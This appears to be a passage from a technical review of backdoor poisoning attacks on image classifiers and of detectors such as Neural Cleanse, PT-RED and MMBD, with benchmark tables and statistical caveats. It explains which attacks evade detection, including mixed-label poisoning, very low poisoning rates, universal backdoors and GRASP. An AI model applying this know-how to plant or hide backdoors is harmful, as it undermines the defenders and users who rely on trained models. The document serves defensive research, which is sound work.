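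*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on image classifiers. The researchers found directions in a trained network's activations and amplified them so that a trigger would make the network classify images of one class as another. They argue that every trained network contains such directions, so an attacker only needs to find them. EX-RAY and CSO both look for features that the model does not normally use to recognise the target class, so neither has a clear basis for calling a backdoor planted if it is built from features the model already uses for that purpose.

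## How often the right class is named, and when detection fails

Published success rates for these methods range from 0% to 100%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between detectors and attacks. The rest comes from what researchers counted as a success, how much poison they used and how few models they tested.

### Three measures of success

Suppose a detector examines 100 models, each with an automobile-to-truck backdoor. It flags 95 as poisoned, identifies truck as the target class in 85, and identifies the pair (automobile, truck) in 60. Its success rate is 95% for detecting poisoning, 85% for identifying the target class, and 60% for identifying the pair.

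On the same models, the rate for pairs can't be higher than the rate for targets, which can't be higher than the rate for flagging. The rate for pairs is therefore a minimum for the other two. If a paper scores only flagging, its rate is a maximum for the other two, and the detector may have named the wrong class in many of the models it flagged.

Even within one experiment, the result can depend on whether source-target pairs or only targets are counted. In 2019, Xiang and colleagues counted pairs for PT-RED, which scored 92% against the one-source chessboard attack. It would have scored 100% if they had counted only targets, as they did for Neural Cleanse.

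Papers also differ in which models they include in their results. UMD's recovery rate counts only class pairs in models it had already detected. If a method detects 90% of poisoned models and recovers 80% of the pairs in those, it recovers 72% of the pairs overall, assuming each model has the same number. AUC, the usual measure in TrojAI, shows how well a method ranks poisoned models above clean ones without setting a threshold, but not whether it names the right classes.

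### The December 2025 benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared several detectors by how often they named the right target class. They trained ten models for each attack, with randomly chosen target classes, and ten clean models for each dataset. Because the detectors' searches start randomly, the researchers ran each detector five times per model, giving 50 trials per detector for each set of ten models. A trial on a poisoned model counted as a success only if the detector reported an attack and named the right target. They did not score the source class, even for PT-RED, which identifies one.

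They also made the attacks hard to detect by using about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still succeeded roughly 90% of the time. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. UNICORN and BTI-DBF are trigger inversion methods that estimate how the attacker inserted the trigger instead of assuming it. CSO is the addition that steers a search away from a class's own features.

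| Detector | Clean | BadNet | Chessboard | Single pixel | Blended patch | WaNet | Input-aware | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 80 | 28 | 80 | 28 | 18 | 28 | 54 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 84 | 86 | 100 | 74 | 24 | 60 | 46 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 94 | 70 | 78 | 60 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 90 | 82 | 96 | 76 | 14 | 56 | 8 |
| PT-RED | 62 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
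| PT-RED with CSO | 72 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| MMBD | 86 | 66 | 32 | 68 | 52 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 96 | 78 | 100 | 84 | 20 | 48 | 36 |

PT-RED was perfect against the chessboard and the single pixel, which add a pattern to the image, but almost always missed the BadNet patch, which replaces part of it. Neural Cleanse did best against BadNet. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of the two to use, so MMBD with CSO would be the safest choice in this table. It scored at least 78% against the first four triggers and raised the fewest false alarms.

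No detector did well against WaNet. BTI-DBF named the right class most often, 24% of the time, but it also flagged every clean model, and picking one of the ten classes at random every time would have been right about 10% of the time. MMBD with CSO named the right class 20% of the time, which is better evidence of a real signal because it flagged clean models in only 4% of trials. Random flags at that rate would have named the right class in about 0.4% of trials.

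### False alarms on clean models

The table gives the percentage of trials on clean models without a false alarm. This percentage varied as much between datasets as between detectors. Yang and colleagues used only the first 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 46 | – |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 62 | 10 |
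| PT-RED | 62 | 42 | 100 |
| MMBD | 86 | 76 | 78 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 86 | 88 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse named the right target class in every trial with a BadNet patch, but it also flagged clean models 90% of the time, so an alarm there is almost no evidence of poisoning. The class it names is still useful to a defender who already knows the model is poisoned, because a random guess among the 40 classes would be right only 2.5% of the time.

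BTI-DBF originally could not classify a model as clean, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold. The table shows results with their lenient threshold. A strict threshold raised the method's score on clean CIFAR-10 models from 0% to 40%, but lowered its detection of the one-to-one BadNet attack from 84% to 42%.

PT-RED recognized only 62% of the clean CIFAR-10 models as clean, whereas in 2019 it recognized all 25. The low poisoning rates can't explain the difference, since clean models contain no poison. Both tests used 100 clean images per class, but this one used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-20 and included only ten clean models. PT-RED's figure for clean CIFAR-10 models was also low in the comparison with UMD, at 70%. A false alarm rate measured on one network may not apply to another.

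### More poison makes a backdoor easier to find

Yang and colleagues repeated four of the all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. The table compares the percentage of successful trials at the two rates.

| Attack | Lower rate | MMBD, lower rate | MMBD, 10% | MMBD with CSO, lower rate | MMBD with CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76 | 88 | 84 | 96 |
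| Label-consistent | 5% | 30 | 78 | 76 | 100 |
| BPP | 1% | 0 | 66 | 36 | 88 |

The extra poison barely helped the BPP attacker, whose attack already succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images at the lower rate. Attackers therefore have a reason to use as little poison as possible, and tests with plenty of it probably overstate how well a detector would work in practice. UNICORN's original paper reported 95% detection of BadNet with 5% poisoning, while this benchmark found 54% for the all-to-one version at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, the figures were 100% and 72%. The original papers' tests may also have differed from the benchmark in other ways.

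In an earlier study, *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) varied the number of poisoned images directly. They compared clean and poisoned models using their own form of trigger inversion, which repairs a copy of the model and then looks for a pattern that works on the original but not on the copy. They measured the AUC for flagging poisoned models.

| Dataset and labels | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUC |
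|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, wrong labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, wrong labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images out of about 50,000, the attack worked more than two-thirds of the time, but the detector did barely better than guessing. Detection improved as the attacker added more poisoned images, then levelled off once the attack was almost perfect. The clean-label attack needed far more poisoned images and was much easier to detect than a dirty-label attack of similar strength.

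Using little poison also has a drawback for the attacker. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that lightly poisoned models were easier to repair. Their repair method moves the model's activations away from their original arrangement while keeping its weights close to their old values, and it doesn't require knowing the target class. With clean images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it reduced the success of six attacks to 4% or less, and they allowed accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points. So a defender who can't identify the affected classes may still be able to remove the backdoor. But each result came from a single model, and two attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum designed to resist the repair still worked after it.

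### The number of source classes

In the benchmark, one-to-one attacks were usually harder to detect than all-to-one attacks with similar poisoning rates. WaNet gives the clearest comparison because both versions used a poisoning rate of 5%. MMBD named the right target in 90% of trials when the attack had nine source classes and in none when it had one. With CSO added, those rates were 88% and 20%.

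For BadNet, with a rate of 0.1% in both versions, the number of sources mattered much less. Neural Cleanse scored 90% with nine sources and 94% with one, and MMBD with CSO scored 92% and 96%. This fits the earlier measurements of collateral damage. While the WaNet trigger rarely worked on images from the uninvolved classes, the one-to-one BadNet trigger worked on many of them, so a detector could find it almost as if those classes were sources.

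Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores against WaNet and similar attacks largely to low poisoning rates. That explanation is less convincing for the one-to-one version, because at a 5% rate the attacker poisoned 2,500 images from one source class, equal to half of that class's training set. The tests with 10% poisoning covered only all-to-one attacks, so it remains unclear whether more poison would expose a WaNet backdoor with a single source class.

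### Backdoors that spare the other classes

The mixed-label attack uses correctly labelled triggered images to reduce collateral damage. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with four triggers (BadNet, chessboard, single pixel and blended patch). The table gives each detector's average score across the four triggers.

| Detector | Ordinary one-to-one attack | Mixed-label version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
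| Neural Cleanse | 75.5 | 37.0 | −38.5 |
| MMBD | 54.5 | 18.0 | −36.5 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 86.0 | 58.0 | −28.0 |
| UNICORN | 54.0 | 35.5 | −18.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 86.0 | 67.5 | −18.5 |
| MMBD with CSO | 89.5 | 77.0 | −12.5 |
| PT-RED | 75.0 | 66.0 | −9.0 |
| PT-RED with CSO | 77.5 | 74.5 | −3.0 |

Neural Cleanse lost the most, while PT-RED, which searches from one class at a time, lost much less. This is further evidence that averaging over source classes hides selective backdoors. MMBD uses no source images, so its loss needs another explanation. The trigger may no longer raise the target's score much unless features of the source class are also present.

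Detection became less accurate as the training set included more correctly labelled triggered images. For BadNet, MMBD with CSO identified the right target class in 96% of trials with no such images, 76% when they made up 0.05% of the training set, and 46% at 0.3%. For the four triggers, the mixed-label models were only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary backdoored models, so a standard accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack.

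Detection was even worse on other kinds of network. Against the mixed-label BadNet attack, MMBD with CSO scored 36% on VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and 20% on a vision transformer. MMBD alone scored zero on both. Mixed labels also lowered the average score of MMBD with CSO from 92% to 65.5% on traffic signs and from 89% to 61% on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks on both datasets had seven source classes.

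MMBD also scored low against attacks that hide the poisoned images' activations among clean ones. Against one of them, DRUPE, it scored 4% alone and 60% with CSO. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it scored 16% alone and 56% with CSO.

### How much ten models can show

Ten models per attack are few. If a detector succeeds on nine of them, its true success rate p could be much lower or higher than 90%. The usual exact method finds the values of p at which a result this extreme would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit solves

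10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025,

where the left side is the chance of at least nine successes. The upper limit solves

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025,

where the left side is the chance of at most nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

Running the detector five times on each model does not turn ten models into fifty. If 45 of 50 independent trials succeeded, the interval would be roughly 78% to 97%. But five runs on one model share the same weights, the same target class and the same trigger. Nine models that always succeed and one that always fails would also give 45 successes out of 50. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model, the 50 trials are worth about

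50 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. This is 50 when the runs are unrelated, about 17 when ρ is 0.5, and ten when every run on a model gives the same answer. The benchmark tables give only totals, so a reader can't calculate ρ.

Differences between detectors need the same caution. Against the one-to-one BadNet attack, CSO raised MMBD's score from 66% to 96%, a gain of 15 trials out of 50. That whole gain could come from three models on which every run changed from failure to success. If CSO made no difference, three models that changed would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four.

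The case for CSO is stronger across attacks. It improved MMBD's score in all 11 one-to-one settings on CIFAR-10, including the four with mixed labels. If MMBD were equally likely to do better with or without CSO in each setting, the same version would do better in all 11 only about once in a thousand times.

Chance also doesn't seem to explain why PT-RED's results on clean models differed between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 all 25 of its answers were correct, which implies a true rate of at least 86%. If its 62% in 2025 is equivalent to about six models out of ten, the true rate is between 26% and 88%. The two ranges barely overlap, so the change of network or some other difference in the tests probably mattered.

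### When few models are poisoned

Even with a precise detection rate, a defender would need to know how common poisoned models are to judge how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a one-to-one BadNet backdoor, and a defender scans 10,000 models with MMBD and CSO at the benchmark's rates of 96% detection and 4% false alarms.

Of the 100 poisoned models, the detector finds 96. Of the 9,900 clean ones, it flags 396. The share of true alarms is

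96 / (96 + 396) ≈ 0.195,

or about one in five. If half of the scanned models were poisoned, as in a typical experiment, the share would be 96%.

The next table shows the same calculation for other results on CIFAR-10, assuming 1 model in 100 carries the stated one-to-one backdoor. A poisoned model counts as missed if the detector names the wrong target.

| Detector and attack | Detection | False alarms | True share of alarms | Poisoned share of the remaining models |
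|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD with CSO, BadNet | 96% | 4% | 19.5% | 0.04% |
| MMBD with CSO, mixed-label BadNet | 70% | 4% | 15.0% | 0.31% |
| MMBD with CSO, WaNet | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 0.83% |
| Neural Cleanse, BadNet | 94% | 28% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| PT-RED, chessboard | 100% | 38% | 2.6% | 0% |

The last column shows how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. For BadNet, passing the scan with MMBD and CSO lowers it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,400. For WaNet, passing lowers it only to about 1 in 120, so the model is almost as likely to have a backdoor as it was before the scan.

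At 96% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be true. The benchmark can't establish a rate that low. A researcher would have to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Repeating the scan on a flagged model helps only if the false alarm came from an unlucky starting point. A class that naturally attracts errors would probably trigger the alarm again.

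### Poison that carries over between classes

All these tests assume that an attack has a few target classes that differ from the rest. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) made every class a target. Each class had its own trigger, but similar classes had similar triggers, so learning one helped the model learn the others.

One attack on ImageNet's 1,000 classes poisoned 2,000 images, an average of two per class and about 0.16% of the dataset. The attacker could then make the classifier assign images to a chosen class with an average success rate of 80.1%. When the triggers were unrelated to one another, the rate was 0.1%.

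Another experiment used exactly one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount grew, attack success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image. With unrelated triggers, adding poison to the other classes made no difference.

The number of poisoned images with a given label can be a poor guide to how vulnerable that class is. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, and one poisoned image would be too few to form a second group of activations. Cleaning the data for one important class would not protect it, because the poison in the other classes would still teach the model most of what the attack requires. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a defender has to protect the whole dataset.

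Searching for an outlying class is also poorly suited to this attack, because there are no unaffected classes for comparison. Repairing the model with triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse reduced the attack's success rate only from 80.1% to 70.1%. With 5,000 poisoned images, the rate fell from 95.5% to 95.1%.

Comparisons between classes can fail even when an attack has only one target. In May 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reported that SmoothInv, another trigger inversion method, did not reliably single out the true target because it also found effective patterns for other classes.

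### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors on models that the competing teams had not seen, so its results depend less on how the teams tuned their detectors. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any images through the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for reference. Trigger inversion was slower but arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

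In the four image classification rounds held in 2020 and early 2021, trigger inversion by the team from Purdue University reached an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. In September 2022, the research institute SRI reached 0.86. These figures measure only how well each team flagged poisoned models.

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can also miss many poisoned models. If the scores of clean and poisoned models followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 4% of clean models would catch only about 56% of poisoned ones.

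The programme also scored teams by cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. Purdue scored between 0.30 and 0.34 in the four rounds. Indiana's method scored 6.19 in August 2020. Its AUC of 0.71 means it ranked the models better than chance, but it was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer, so a defender could not have relied on its probabilities.

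Throughout the programme, detectors often overfitted to the models supplied for training or to features of a particular round. Many still worked well when the network design or source dataset changed, but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, although the gains from combining did not always carry over to models held back for a final check.

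The report also identifies cases where trigger inversion struggles, such as when several triggers lead to the same target or a trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can also make the search harder. Gradient-based searches tend to succeed because a poisoned model's output often changes little when the trigger changes slightly, so the search can approach the trigger gradually. The GRASP attack makes the model respond to a much narrower range of patterns, and it evaded these searches without weakening the backdoor.
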